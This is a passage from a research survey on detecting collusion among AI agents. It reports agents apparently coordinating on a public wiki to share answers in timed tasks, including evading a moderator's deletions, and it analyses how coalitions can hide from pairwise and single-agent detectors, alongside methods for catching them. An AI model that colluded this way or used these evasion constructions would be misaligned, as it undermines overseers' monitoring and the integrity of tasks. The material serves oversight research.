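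Deception Split ranked first here but did no better than guessing on Verdict. All five methods were perfect on Core, so an overseer couldn't have used Core results to choose the right one in advance.

### A message board on a public wiki

Emergent collusion on a much larger scale became public in September 2026. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers, documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents used a small German wiki to share answers while working on timed lookup tasks with several rounds of questions. The investigators call this collusion because it gave the agents an advantage their developers hadn't intended. They believe these agents were a different swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

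According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a secondary account on a company's blog, the task contained no instruction to collaborate, and the agents shared no memory. The investigators could see the agents' posts but not their private reasoning, so the case for calling the coordination emergent depends on those posts. As of early September, OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*.

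The posts do show agents adjusting to obstacles. When a volunteer moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ. Another warned that a session would probably end once an agent gave its final answer, and told others to post the answer on the wiki first. noze suggests that the agents converged on one meeting place because models with the same training tend to respond to the same problem in the same way. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on these agents.

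No specialised detector appears in the public account. The moderator saw what looked like spam, and the investigators found the wiki by searching the internet for signs of agents communicating. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), so the full extent is unknown. Outsiders also can't try a probe on these agents, because they have no access to the activations.

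### Rules that found nothing

The investigators released the wiki's edit history, so outsiders can analyse it. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) wrote rules to label the behaviour in each of 13,692 edits. The first version applied the rules in a fixed order and gave each edit only the label from the first rule it matched.

A broad rule near the start of the order caused the trouble. It labelled an edit "coordination" if a different agent had made the previous edit to the same page within 24 hours, which is true of 62% of edits. For example, an agent might restore a page that the moderator deleted, a few hours after another agent edited it. The edit shows persistence, but the coordination rule labels it first, so the persistence rule never runs. Four behaviours scored exactly zero. Murtuza then let each edit carry several labels and fixed other faults.

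| Behaviour | What the corrected rule looks for | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Restoring a page that the moderator deleted | 0 | 0.45% of edits |
| Adaptation | Editing a page within seven days of a deletion | 0 | 3.02% |
| Exploitation | A link posted close to a logged success on the same page | 0 | 0.69% |
| Probing | Signs of testing or inspecting the system | 0 | 0 |
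| Communication | Words typical of messages between agents | 33 edits | 4,320 edits (31.6%) |

The order of the rules was only one cause of the zeros. About 88% of the adaptation edits also match the coordination rule, as do 80% of the exploitation edits and 65% of the persistence edits, so the coordination rule alone would have left some of each. The files also named pages in two different ways, so none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a page with an edit history. After Murtuza fixed this, 3,969 did. The first version also removed agents with few edits before it looked for persistence, although the persistence rule should find agents that appear once to restore a page.

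Even then, measured persistence stayed at zero because the rule searched for a "recreate" event that the log never used. A different field in the log linked 62 edits by 53 agents to the deletions those edits had reversed. Measured probing is still zero because the log doesn't record which page or agent a probe belongs to, so we can't tell from this data whether any agent probed the system.

The search also missed communication because its first list of keywords contained ordinary terms such as "message", "send" and "reply", while the agents wrote about relays, cohorts and numbered rounds. An overseer might well choose the same ordinary terms in advance. Murtuza found the agents' vocabulary only by reading samples of the posts, and a list based on it matched about 130 times as many edits. In a check of 132 of these edits, every one contained a strong term such as "relay". This shows that the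 new list matched the intended words, but Murtuza reports no similar check of the edits it didn't match, so it may still miss many messages.

### A test that pointed the wrong way

Murtuza also tested whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance would predict. The test counts these pairs of edits, then shuffles the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and recounts after each shuffle.

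An error in the test produced what looked like overwhelming evidence of coordination, and it would have done the same for agents that had nothing to do with one another. The program had already discarded every pair of edits from a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents and the real data had to score 100%. The shuffles put the same name on both edits of some pairs, so they could only score lower. None of the 2,000 shuffles matched the real data, which gave a p-value of 0.0005, the smallest possible with that many shuffles.

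The corrected test covered 606 agents with at least five edits each and left out a few pages that almost everyone had edited. In 88.6% of the pairs, the two edits came from different agents, a significantly smaller share than in the shuffled data. The dominant pattern was therefore one agent editing a page several times in a row. Yet nearly a third of all edits contained the language of messages between agents, and the posts the investigators quoted leave little doubt that agents were helping one another.

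Both findings can be true, because the test could hardly have detected coordination. If 606 agents were equally active, shuffling would assign the two edits in a pair to different agents more than 99% of the time. Coordination could barely raise that figure, but ordinary editing sessions could easily lower it. Murtuza also warns that the test has limited power with so many agents. An overseer who relied on this statistic alone would have concluded that the agents mostly worked separately.

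### The missing comparison

None of these tests uses the same task to compare a detector's performance on scripted colluders with its performance on colluders trained by reinforcement learning. Mohsin and Rahman, Xu and colleagues, and Miao and colleagues included no colluders trained this way. Neither did Rose and colleagues, although they cite work by Mathew and colleagues in which badly specified training rewards led to simple hidden signalling. The investigators of the wiki agents don't know whether the agents were being trained or tested when they posted.

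Eschenbaum and Meylahn came closest by applying their graph measures to both theoretical and learned pricing strategies. But they set no alarm threshold, so recall can't be compared between the two groups.

For language-model agents, the evidence is indirect and mixed. Mohsin and Rahman's probe detected a goal that agents had learned in training, but they had learned it by imitating agents that were instructed to collude. The agents in Verdict had no such examples to imitate, and the probe's scores were no better than guessing. However, some or most of those agents may not have been colluding.

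## Why can tests of single agents and pairs miss a coalition?

Many of the detectors described so far score agents one at a time or compare them in pairs, as Murtuza did with edits on the wiki. Some coalitions are undetectable by either method, however long the record, and a small auction shows why.

### Three bidders who look independent

In each round of an auction, one object goes to the highest bidder, who pays their bid. The object is worth 1 to every bidder, and each bids 0.6 or 0.4 with equal chance. If two bidders choose independently, at least one bids 0.6 in three-quarters of rounds, so the seller receives 0.55 on average. If their bids always match, the seller receives 0.6 half the time and 0.4 the other half, or 0.50 on average. Each bidder's own record still looks like a series of fair coin tosses, but comparing the two records shows that they are identical.

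A coalition of three can pass a test of pairs too. Suppose either none or exactly two of the three bidders bid high in each round, and the coalition picks at random among the four patterns that fit this rule. Each bidder then bids high half the time. Any two bidders both bid high in one pattern, both bid low in another, and differ in the remaining two, just as often as independent bidders would. But all three bid low in a quarter of the rounds instead of an eighth, so the seller gets 0.55 on average instead of 0.575.

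Two quantities from information theory describe the difference. The entropy $H(X)$ measures how uncertain $X$ is, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Total correlation applies the same idea to a whole group:

$$\mathrm{TC}(X_1,\dots,X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

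The total correlation is zero only if all the agents act independently. In the even-number coalition, each bid has an entropy of 1 bit and each pair of bids has 2 bits, so the mutual information of every pair is $1+1-2=0$. Any two bids determine the third, so the three together have only four equally likely patterns, or 2 bits, and the total correlation is $3-2=1$ bit.

| Conduct of three bidders | Seller receives | Mutual information of pairs | Total correlation |
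|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.575 | 0 | 0 |
| Two match, one independent | 0.55 | 1 bit for the matching pair | 1 bit |
| All match | 0.50 | 1 bit for every pair | 2 bits |
| Even number of high bids | 0.55 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Odd number of high bids | 0.60 | 0 | 1 bit |

In the last row, at least one bidder always bids high, which benefits the seller. Total correlation is the same there as in the harmful case above it, so a detector also needs to measure who gains.

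The trick works for any coalition of $m \geq 3$ members. If they always produce an even number of high bids, any $m-1$ of them look completely independent, and only a test of all $m$ together can find the pattern. But the three bidders save only 0.025 a round by hiding this way, a third of what they would save by matching, and no other pattern with independent pairs would save them more. The saving from the even-number rule is $0.2/2^m$, so it halves with each additional member.

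### Hiding in the unexplained part of a bid

Real bids depend on what is for sale, and an auditor can predict part of each one from public information. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, place the conspiracy in the remainder. (A marginal is the distribution of one agent's bids considered alone.) The members share a secret key. Each round, every member combines the key with the public round number to compute the same random-looking value $z_t$, without sending a message. If the unexplained part of an honest bid follows a bell curve, member $i$ uses

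$$\varepsilon_{it} = \sqrt{\rho}\,z_t + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_{it}$$

where $e_{it}$ is private noise and $\rho$ sets how closely the members move together. If $z_t$ and $e_{it}$ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, so does $\varepsilon_{it}$, whatever the value of $\rho$. A further transformation extends this to other distributions.

Because $z_t$ is new each round, a member's whole history has the same distribution as an honest bidder's. A test that uses only that history and flags 5% of honest bidders will therefore also flag 5% of conspirators, however long the record is. In simulations with two conspirators among eight bidders, Xu, Wu and colleagues tried six statistics on single bidders and got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. A test of pairs on the same data found the conspiracy essentially every time.

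The proof holds only if the shared value is new each round. If half of it carries over from one round to the next, a member's consecutive bids have a correlation of 0.40, which a test of that member alone can detect. Agents that coordinate through something that changes slowly, such as last week's prices, could be detected this way.

The collusion also has to be profitable. If each bidder's distribution of bids stays the same, the seller's average revenue is lowest when the bids match. For two bidders who each bid anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal chance, the average highest bid is 1/2 if they match and 2/3 if they are independent. It is 3/4 if one always bids high when the other bids low, so taking turns loses money. But the coalition doesn't necessarily gain what the seller loses. Against an outsider who always bids 0.9, matching reduced the profit of two colluders from 0.0093 to 0.0050,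 because they won less often. The coalition gained in every simulation in which the outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably.

Swap regret, the best of the price audits discussed earlier, may not help here. The conspirators have regret, since each could earn more by reacting to the shared value. But honest bidders whose bids contain unexplained noise have regret too, and in the simulations the conspirators had less regret than the honest bidders. An audit lenient enough to pass those bidders would therefore also pass the conspirators. Xu, Wu and colleagues checked this result in several settings but did not prove it in general, and it assumes that the unexplained variation is noise. If the variation reflects private information that bidders use well, honest bidders would have little regret and a stricter audit might work.

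The argument about single histories extends to pairs. If the three bidders in the even-number coalition pick a new pattern each round, the joint history of any two is statistically identical to that of two honest bidders, so a test that uses one pair's record flags them no more often than it flags honest bidders. In the conspiracy that Xu, Wu and colleagues built, the joint history of two members does differ from that of honest bidders, because a shared value links every member to every other.

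### Bidders that share a model

Two firms that deploy the same language model may not need a secret key, since both copies might respond to the same auction in similar ways. To test this, Xu, Wu and colleagues gave twenty models from nineteen developers three prompts each, which made sixty bidders. The bidders played 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. The researchers removed whatever an auditor could predict from six features of each order and measured how closely the remainders moved together.

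At a temperature of 0.3, two bidders with the same model had an average correlation of 0.053 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078), compared with 0.0001 for two bidders with different models. An auditor who used only two of the six features would have found 0.110 for same-model pairs and 0.023 for different-model pairs, so some of the apparent coordination was a shared response to information that this auditor ignored.

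The effect is real at that temperature but very small. Over 200 rounds, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.07, so an auditor could not have picked out a typical pair, and the effect appeared only in the average of sixty pairs. With all six features removed, the interval excluded zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. The correlation fell as the temperature rose, from 0.070 at zero to −0.004 at the top setting, and Xu, Wu and colleagues suggest that regulators could consider requiring a higher temperature. The tests included small and older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

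This experiment shows that agents can become linked without a message or an instruction. It doesn't show that they profited from the link. Xu, Wu and colleagues decline to estimate a profit because the estimate depends heavily on what the auditor removes first.

### When honest bidders move together

Pairwise tests can find this kind of coupling in a simulation because simulated honest bidders are independent, but real honest bidders may not be. Xu, Wu and colleagues examined 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, where companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added next. The data contain 77,684 bids from 39 builders, each with a lasting identity.

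Among the 164 pairs of builders that had met in at least 1,000 rounds, one in twenty had a correlation above 0.909 after the effect of public information was removed. Shuffling the bids to break any real connection lowered that cutoff to 0.050. If the pairs are honest, an auditor who will accept a 5% false-alarm rate must set the threshold at 0.909, and any conspiracy with a weaker correlation will usually go undetected.

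More data would not lower the threshold much. Among 55 pairs that had met at least 3,000 times, using 3,000 rounds instead of 100 cut the shuffled figure from 0.153 to 0.028 but the real figure only from 0.910 to 0.893. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of each pair's correlation, but it doesn't remove the real differences between honest pairs.

Some of the correlation comes from operators that lawfully run several identities. Removing the known cases lowered the threshold to 0.81, and also removing pairs that bid at nearly the same moment lowered it to 0.50. The researchers estimate that a five-member coalition just under the 0.50 threshold could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue, and a two-member coalition 0.46%.

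The remaining pairs may not all be honest. If some collude, the 0.50 threshold is higher than it needs to be, and if the timing rule removed genuine competitors, the threshold is too low. The public information also left 44.5% of the variation in bids unexplained. In the language-model experiment, a better-informed auditor found less correlation, and one might here too. Block builders don't run language models, so this market is evidence of how difficult pairwise screening is, but not of how learned coalitions behave.

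Five pairs had correlations of up to 0.992 and hardly ever outbid each other. Each pair belonged to a single operator, so the clearest signs of a conspiracy came from lawful conduct. Xu, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend counting the independent decision-makers in a market. On one day of data, grouping 40 identities under 23 operators raised the Herfindahl index, a measure of concentration from near 0 to 1, from 0.066 to 0.228. A regulator could then see that the market was concentrated even if nobody could prove a conspiracy.

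### Scoring pairs of poker players

Correlation ignores who gains. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, measured gains directly in a short form of three-player poker. Their method starts with a value function $V_j(h)$, which estimates how much player $j$ would win if everyone played on from situation $h$ by a fixed reference strategy. Each time player $k$ acts, the estimate for every player moves. The sum of these changes,

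$$C(j,k) = \sum_{\text{moves by } k} \bigl[V_j(\text{after}) - V_j(\text{before})\bigr]$$

is the effect of $k$'s play on $j$. Listing it for every $j$ and $k$ gives a collusion table, and two scores for each pair follow from the table:

- Total Impact is the pair's combined effect on itself, $C(a,a)+C(a,b)+C(b,a)+C(b,b)$.
- Marginal Impact measures how much better each player treats the other than it treats everyone else. It adds $C(b,a)$ minus $a$'s average effect on the remaining players to the same difference for $b$.

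In an example from the paper, A's moves lower A's payoff by 3 and C's by 5 but raise B's by 8, while B's moves lower B's payoff by 6 and C's by 7 but raise A's by 13. The Total Impact of A and B is $-3+13+8-6=12$. Their Marginal Impact is $(8+5)+(13+7)=33$.

Mazrooei and colleagues changed the reward so that each colluder valued its partner's winnings at 0.9 times its own, then let a learning algorithm find strategies by playing against itself. People chose the partners and the shared goal, but the agents learned their own tactics, so they are closer to emergent colluders than language models that follow a secret brief are.

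The colluders were part of a population of 14 agents, with a strong and a weak version of each of seven types. Some of the others colluded by accident because they always played as if the player to their left or right were a partner. Every possible group of three played a million hands. Of the 91 pairs, Total Impact ranked the strong colluders first and the weak colluders second with one value function, and first and fourth with another. Marginal Impact ranked them second and third with both functions, behind a pair of accidental colluders. The weak colluders lost money overall, so a search for unusually successful players would have missed them. The method only ranks pairs and has no threshold for flagging collusion.

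The even-number coalition would show up faintly in a collusion table. Suppose the log lists the three sealed bids in random order and the reference strategy tosses a fair coin for each bid. The first two bids make no difference on average. The last one completes the pattern, which earns each member 0.0083 more per round than a coin toss would have. Each pair's Total Impact then averages 0.011 a round, compared with zero for honest bidders. Total Impact works here because the value function uses the bids and profits of all three, so it isn't strictly a pairwise test even though it produces a score for each pair. Marginal Impact would be zero if the table covered only the bidders, because each member helps the other two equally. The auditor would also need to know what the object is worth to each bidder and have a long enough record to separate so small an effect from luck.

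### Mutual information between actions

In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) use the mutual information between agents' actions, a method that requires no value function. They report that it detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended it to poker. The varying levels suggest that they controlled how strongly the agents colluded.

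This measure is zero for every pair of agents in the even-number coalition, but it is 1 bit between one bidder and the other two taken together. The formula is therefore adequate if the auditor applies it to the right group.

Joint behaviour becomes difficult to estimate as groups grow. Twenty agents with two actions each have over a million possible patterns, which is one reason to test pairs instead. Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, test pairs using the agents' hidden states, or activations. They calculate the mutual information of every pair, use it as the strength of a link in a network, and look for the weakest place to cut the network in two. In one test, twelve agents learned from rewards for acting like the others in their group, and the method recovered the groups. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that different group structures can produce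 similar pairwise networks. If hidden states followed the even-number pattern, every link would have zero strength, so the method would have no network to divide.

Another recent method, J-PACT, also looks for colluding pairs in agents' internal states, without labelled examples. According to *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026), it finds them only "up to their complement". In a group of four, it can split the agents into two pairs but cannot determine which pair is colluding.

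### Favours that travel in a ring

Members of a coalition can also avoid suspicion by never repaying a favour directly. Suppose A helps B, B helps C and C helps A, with each favour costing the giver 1 and earning the receiver 2. Every member is 1 better off per round, at the expense of outsiders. The Total Impact of A and B is $-1-1+2=0$, the same as for two strangers, because the score omits the 2 that A receives from C. Two players who traded favours directly would score 2. Any test for mutual help between two agents would also miss this coalition.

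Marginal Impact does better. When three of six players form a ring, each pair in the ring scores 2.0, compared with 4.5 for two players who trade favours directly and zero or less for every other pair, so an auditor with enough data would find the ring.

A larger coalition can spread its favours across more pairs. If eleven members each do one favour a round, helping the other ten in turn, each pair has a Total Impact of −1.6, so the members appear to be bad for each other. Each pair's Marginal Impact is less than a tenth of a reciprocating pair's. Yet the table's entries for all eleven members add up to +11 a round. Mazrooei and colleagues didn't test rings or large coalitions. Since nobody at a three-player table can profit if all three collude, a ring in their data would have had to operate across several tables.

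An auditor who can set tasks for the agents doesn't have to wait for a pattern in the record. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) describes a game in which one agent can give up 1 so that another receives 2. The agent accepts if the two share their winnings and refuses if it keeps only its own. A series of such offers could expose the even-number coalition, even though its bids look independent when checked in pairs. But the method assumes that members pool their rewards and respond as well as they can. If each member keeps what it receives, an agent might refuse a single offer that promises nothing in return.

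### Have learners formed such coalitions?

The even-number coalition proves that a harmful group can have independent pairs. Whether learners form such groups is an empirical question, and none of the studies discussed here reports a case of it.

When researchers have observed learners coordinating, the learners have usually matched each other's actions, which pairwise tests can detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyses algorithms that experiment independently but still become linked because each one's payoff depends on what the others do. They choose the same action too often. In the experiment above, bidders that shared a model also tended to move in the same direction. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cartels formed without prompting in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Those agents could send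 messages, so an overseer could have checked the messages for signs of a cartel.

There is more evidence for favours that aren't directly repaid. On the German wiki described in the previous section, an agent that posted its answer just before its session ended helped later visitors who could no longer repay it. This resembles an open chain of favours more than a closed ring. The edit log doesn't record who read an answer and used it.

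*Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) describes engineered collusion that passes weaker tests but fails a test of the complete joint behaviour. This shows that such collusion is possible, though the choices came from a rule written for the purpose. The paper also applies its test to 53 matches between sports teams and rejects the hypothesis that the teams chose separately ($p = 0.015$). That may indicate corruption, but it isn't evidence about learning algorithms. The test also allows for shared randomness, so the even-number coalition would probably pass, because its members need only a shared random draw.

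Matching gains the three bidders three times as much as the even-number pattern, so learners have a reason to prefer it. Neither is easy to reach one member at a time. If tied bidders win equally often, two who start to match earn a combined 0.267 a round, down from 0.283 when all three are independent, and only the third bidder gains. (Matching pairs gained in the simulations by Xu, Wu and colleagues, which used a different model of bidding.) The even-number pattern gains nothing until all three follow it, because the bids become fully independent if one member tosses its own coin. Reward alone therefore gives learners little reason to find the even-number pattern. The lack of observed cases is only weak evidence that they don't find it, because a study that measured only pairs would have missed it.

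A pairwise detector could change these incentives. Matching earns the three bidders a combined 0.075 more per round than independent bidding, and the hidden even-number pattern earns them 0.025 more. If being caught matching costs them more than 0.05 a round on average, the even-number pattern becomes the better choice, and training under such a penalty would reward learners for finding it. Mazrooei and colleagues' colluders learned from a reward that didn't depend on the detector's scores.

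## How can a detector search for a coalition of unknown size and membership?

A test of joint behaviour exposes the even-number coalition only if the auditor applies it to the right bidders. A set of $n$ agents has $2^n - n - 1$ subsets with at least two members, so twenty agents have 1,048,555 possible coalitions. Testing them all takes computing time and produces false positives, because among a million honest groups some will look guilty by chance.

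### Scoring a group against honest behaviour

Suppose first that the auditor suspects one particular group $G$ and knows how it would collude. Let $p_0(X)$ be the probability of the record $X$ if everyone is honest, and $p_G(X)$ its probability if $G$ colludes. The likelihood ratio is $\Lambda_G = p_G(X)/p_0(X)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that raises an alarm when $\Lambda_G$ exceeds a threshold catches this coalition at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate.

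When the group is unknown, Rose and colleagues describe two ways to proceed. The generalised likelihood ratio uses the group that fits the record best:

$$\Lambda_{\text{GLR}} = \frac{\max_G \max_{\theta} \, p_G(X \mid \theta)}{\max_{\theta_0} \, p_0(X \mid \theta_0)}$$

Here $\theta$ covers whatever the auditor doesn't know about the collusion, such as how strongly it shifts behaviour, and $\theta_0$ does the same for honest agents. The mixture likelihood ratio averages over the groups, with weights $\pi(G)$ that add up to 1:

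$$\Lambda_{\text{mix}} = \sum_G \pi(G)\,\Lambda_G$$

Giving every possible coalition equal weight favours large coalitions. Among 20 agents, nearly three-quarters of the possible coalitions have 8 to 12 members and only 190 are pairs, so the pairs together get about 0.02% of the total weight. An auditor who considers a pair as likely as a group of ten could instead give each size the same total weight. The generalised ratio needs no weights and identifies a suspect group, although that group may fit well only by chance.

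A uniformly most powerful test would catch every possible coalition at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for an unknown group and think none is likely to exist. None exists in the simple case where a probe gives each agent a score, honest scores follow the standard bell curve, and colluding raises a member's score by a fixed amount. The best test for a coalition of A and B adds their two scores and ignores everyone else's, but the best test for C and D uses only C's and D's scores, so no single test is best for both coalitions.

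A similar choice arises with tests that treat all agents alike. The table shows how often two such tests would detect a coalition among 20 agents at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Coalition | Add all 20 scores | Take the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 members, scores raised by 3 | 16% | 63% |
| 15 members, scores raised by 0.8 | 64% | 9% |

An auditor who doesn't know the coalition's size or the strength of its signal can't know which test to prefer. This fits the NARCBench results, in which no way of combining the scores was best in every case.

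### Scanning without checking every group

A scan statistic is the highest score that any group reaches in a search. Epidemiologists use scans to look for clusters of disease on a map. With the bell-curve scores above, take a group of $k$ agents whose scores add up to $S$, where $S$ is positive. If the auditor sets the unknown shift to its best-fitting value, $S/k$, the group's evidence is

$$\ln \Lambda_G = \frac{S^2}{2k}$$

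For any given size, the best group consists of the agents with the highest scores. The auditor can therefore sort the agents by score and compare only the top two, the top three and so on. With 20 agents, this shortcut, called fast subset scanning, reduces the number of groups to check from 1,048,555 to 19.

In the earlier committee example, the four agents score 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The scan gives the top pair 3.24, the top three 2.41 and all four 1.62, so it identifies the colluding pair without needing the number of colluders in advance. If one honest agent scores 2.0 by chance and the others score 0, the best group scores only 1.0.

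The alarm threshold has to account for the number of groups the detector searches. Among 20 honest agents, the highest-scoring group typically scores about 4, which is more than the colluding pair scored in the committee of four. An auditor who kept the small committee's threshold would make a false accusation in most sets of 20 honest agents.

Averaging has a shortcut too. If $L_i$ is the likelihood ratio for agent $i$ alone, and the scores are independent once the coalition is fixed, then

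$$\sum_{|G|\ge 2}\ \prod_{i\in G} L_i = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1+L_i) - 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i$$

The right-hand side takes about 20 multiplications for 20 agents.

Both shortcuts work because a group's evidence combines separate evidence about each member. In the even-number coalition, every member looks honest on its own, so every $L_i$ is 1. Sorting the agents therefore doesn't help, and the auditor has to examine whole groups.

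### Twenty bidders and one hidden rule

Suppose an unknown coalition among 20 bidders always produces an even number of high bids, while honest bidders bid high or low independently with equal chance. An honest group has a one-half chance of producing an even number of high bids in each auction, so the chance that it does so $T$ times in a row is $2^{-T}$. This example illustrates only how hard the search is. Three colluders would save almost nothing, because at least one of the 17 outsiders would almost always bid high.

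The auditor looks for groups whose number of high bids is always even or always odd, leaving until later the question of who gains. That gives two patterns for each of $N$ groups. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 1%, the auditor needs

$$2N \times 2^{-T} \le 0.01$$

If every auction fits the rule, 18 auctions are enough to search all 1,140 trios, and 28 are enough to search all 1,048,555 groups, which is over 900 times as many.

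A laptop can quickly check every possible group among 20 bidders. With 40 bidders, the figures rise only to 21 and 48 auctions, but the number of possible groups rises to about 1.1 trillion. For the 1,200 or so agents on the OpenAI message board, the number of possible groups has 362 digits. Checking only the 287 million trios would be manageable, and 36 rounds of such data would be enough.

If coalition members never break their rule, a detector can use algebra to identify them instead of searching through possible coalitions. With high bids coded as 1 and low bids as 0, each auction gives one equation about which bidders belong to the coalition, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Solving these equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, takes thousands of steps rather than millions.

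Those equations no longer work if even one auction breaks the rule. Suppose the members keep the rule in a randomly chosen share $q$ of auctions and bid independently in the rest. The number of high bids is then even in a share $(1+q)/2$ of auctions, and the auditor has to count how often each possible group fits the rule. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise, and nobody has found a fast general solution. The last three rows below show roughly how many auctions the auditor needs to catch the coalition nine times out of ten, with the same 1% limit on false alarms.

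| Share of auctions in which members keep the rule | Searching trios | Searching all groups |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 28 |
| Half | 125 | 190 |
| A fifth | 810 | 1,220 |
| A tenth | 3,300 | 4,900 |

When a coalition colludes in only a small share of auctions, halving that share roughly quadruples the number of auctions the auditor needs to detect it. The coalition's average gain per auction only halves, so it can take about twice as much in total before the auditor catches it, unless the auditor also limits how long the same agents may work together.

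The auditor may not want to guess the rule in advance. For a group with any pattern of joint behaviour, the generalised likelihood ratio against independent bidding is tied to the total correlation that the auditor measures in the record:

$$\log_2 \Lambda_G = T \times \widehat{\mathrm{TC}}(G)$$

The even-number coalition has a total correlation of 1 bit, so its ratio doubles with each auction. But short records inflate measured total correlation, and the error grows with the size of the group. Ten bidders have 1,024 possible patterns of bids. A record of 190 auctions can contain at most 190 of them, so ten honest bidders would appear to have a total correlation of more than 2 bits when the true value is zero. Searching for any possible pattern is therefore practical for trios but needs far more data for large groups.

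### An alarm that can sound at any time

The calculations so far assume that the auditor decides in advance how many auctions to examine. An auditor who instead runs a new test every day at the 1% significance level will eventually accuse honest bidders.

A running likelihood ratio avoids this. It starts at 1, and after each round the auditor multiplies it by how much likelier the new data $x_t$ are under collusion than under honesty, given everything seen before:

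$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_{t-1} \times \frac{p_1(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p_0(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

This works like a gambler's stake in a bet against honesty. If the agents are honest the bet is fair, so the stake is expected to stay where it is. Ville's inequality, which Rose and colleagues use for their sequential tests, limits how often a fair bet can get lucky:

$$P\Bigl(\max_t \Lambda_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\Bigr) \le \alpha$$

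For a 1% false-alarm rate the auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 100, and may check after every round.

To search for the even-number coalition, the auditor divides the initial stake of 1 equally among all 2,097,110 combinations of a group and a pattern. Each bet doubles when its pattern holds and falls to zero when the pattern fails. The bet on the true coalition is worth $2^T/2{,}097{,}110$, which is 64 after 27 auctions and 128 after 28. The alarm therefore comes at the 28th auction, as before, although the auditor did not fix the length of the record in advance.

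The auditor must divide the stake among the combinations being searched. If the auditor instead put a full unit on every combination and watched only the best bet, that bet would reach 128 after seven auctions even if every bidder were honest, because some 16,000 combinations would still fit. Rose and colleagues warn that the sequential procedure can lose its strict guarantee if it uses a generalised or mixture ratio. Unlike the generalised ratio, the mixture keeps the guarantee when its weights are fixed and the honest distribution is known, because an average of fair bets is also fair.

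Auditors seldom know the honest distribution exactly. If several models of honest behaviour are plausible, the auditor can keep a separate stake against each and base any alarm on the smallest. This prevents false alarms caused by using the wrong model of honesty, but it slows detection. Rose and colleagues also note that a test that may stop at any time generally takes longer to confirm collusion than one whose length is fixed in advance.

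Any existing detector can supply the evidence for such a bet if the auditor can turn its score into a p-value, the chance that honest agents would score at least as high. One of the conversions that Rose and colleagues give is

$$F(p) = \frac{1-p+p\ln p}{p\,(\ln p)^2}$$

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by about 4.5, and an unremarkable 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. Three results of 0.01 in a row bring it to 88, just short of the alarm threshold. Each p-value must be valid given the earlier rounds, so ten scores from one conversation don't automatically count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

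### Building a group from its links

Several recent methods identify a coalition's members without checking every possible group. They measure links between agents and look for a tightly connected part of the network. Berg and colleagues partition a network of hidden states, while J-PACT, from *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, compares the concepts that agents share. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines who supports whom in conversation. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on simulated reviewers who trade favours at a scientific conference.

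| Method | What counts as a link | What it returns | How the coalition arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral partition | Mutual information between two agents' hidden states | Two camps, which it can divide again | Experimenters planted it through rewards or a written description |
| J-PACT | Concepts that two agents share more with each other than with the rest | One pair | Prompts told the agents to collude |
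| GroupGuard | Messages of support or criticism | Agents to cut off | Prompts named each agent's accomplices |
| Dense-block detectors in CABAL | Strong bids on another reviewer's papers, or on the same papers | One dense group | Prompts named the ring and its targets |

All four rely on pairwise links, so they would also miss the even-number coalition. Only the agents in the first row learned any of their coordination from reward, and the experimenters still chose their groups.

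### Cutting a network of hidden states

Berg and colleagues look for the split into camps $A$ and $B$ with the lowest normalised cut:

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}$$

The cut is the total strength of the links between the camps, and a camp's volume is the sum of its members' link strengths. Suppose four agents form two pairs, with a link of 0.5 within each pair and a link of 0.1 between any two agents in different pairs. Separating the pairs gives 0.57, while splitting off one agent gives 1.33. Trying every split would again take exponential time, so Berg and colleagues approximate the best one. They compute an eigenvector of a matrix derived from the links, then put agents with positive entries in one camp and those with negative entries in the other.

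The twelve learning agents formed three teams of four, each containing two closer pairs. The first cut kept every team whole in four of five runs, and repeated cuts recovered all six pairs in all five. In a test where two agents swapped teams during training, the method found the new teams in all five runs, after the agents' rewards had returned to their old level.

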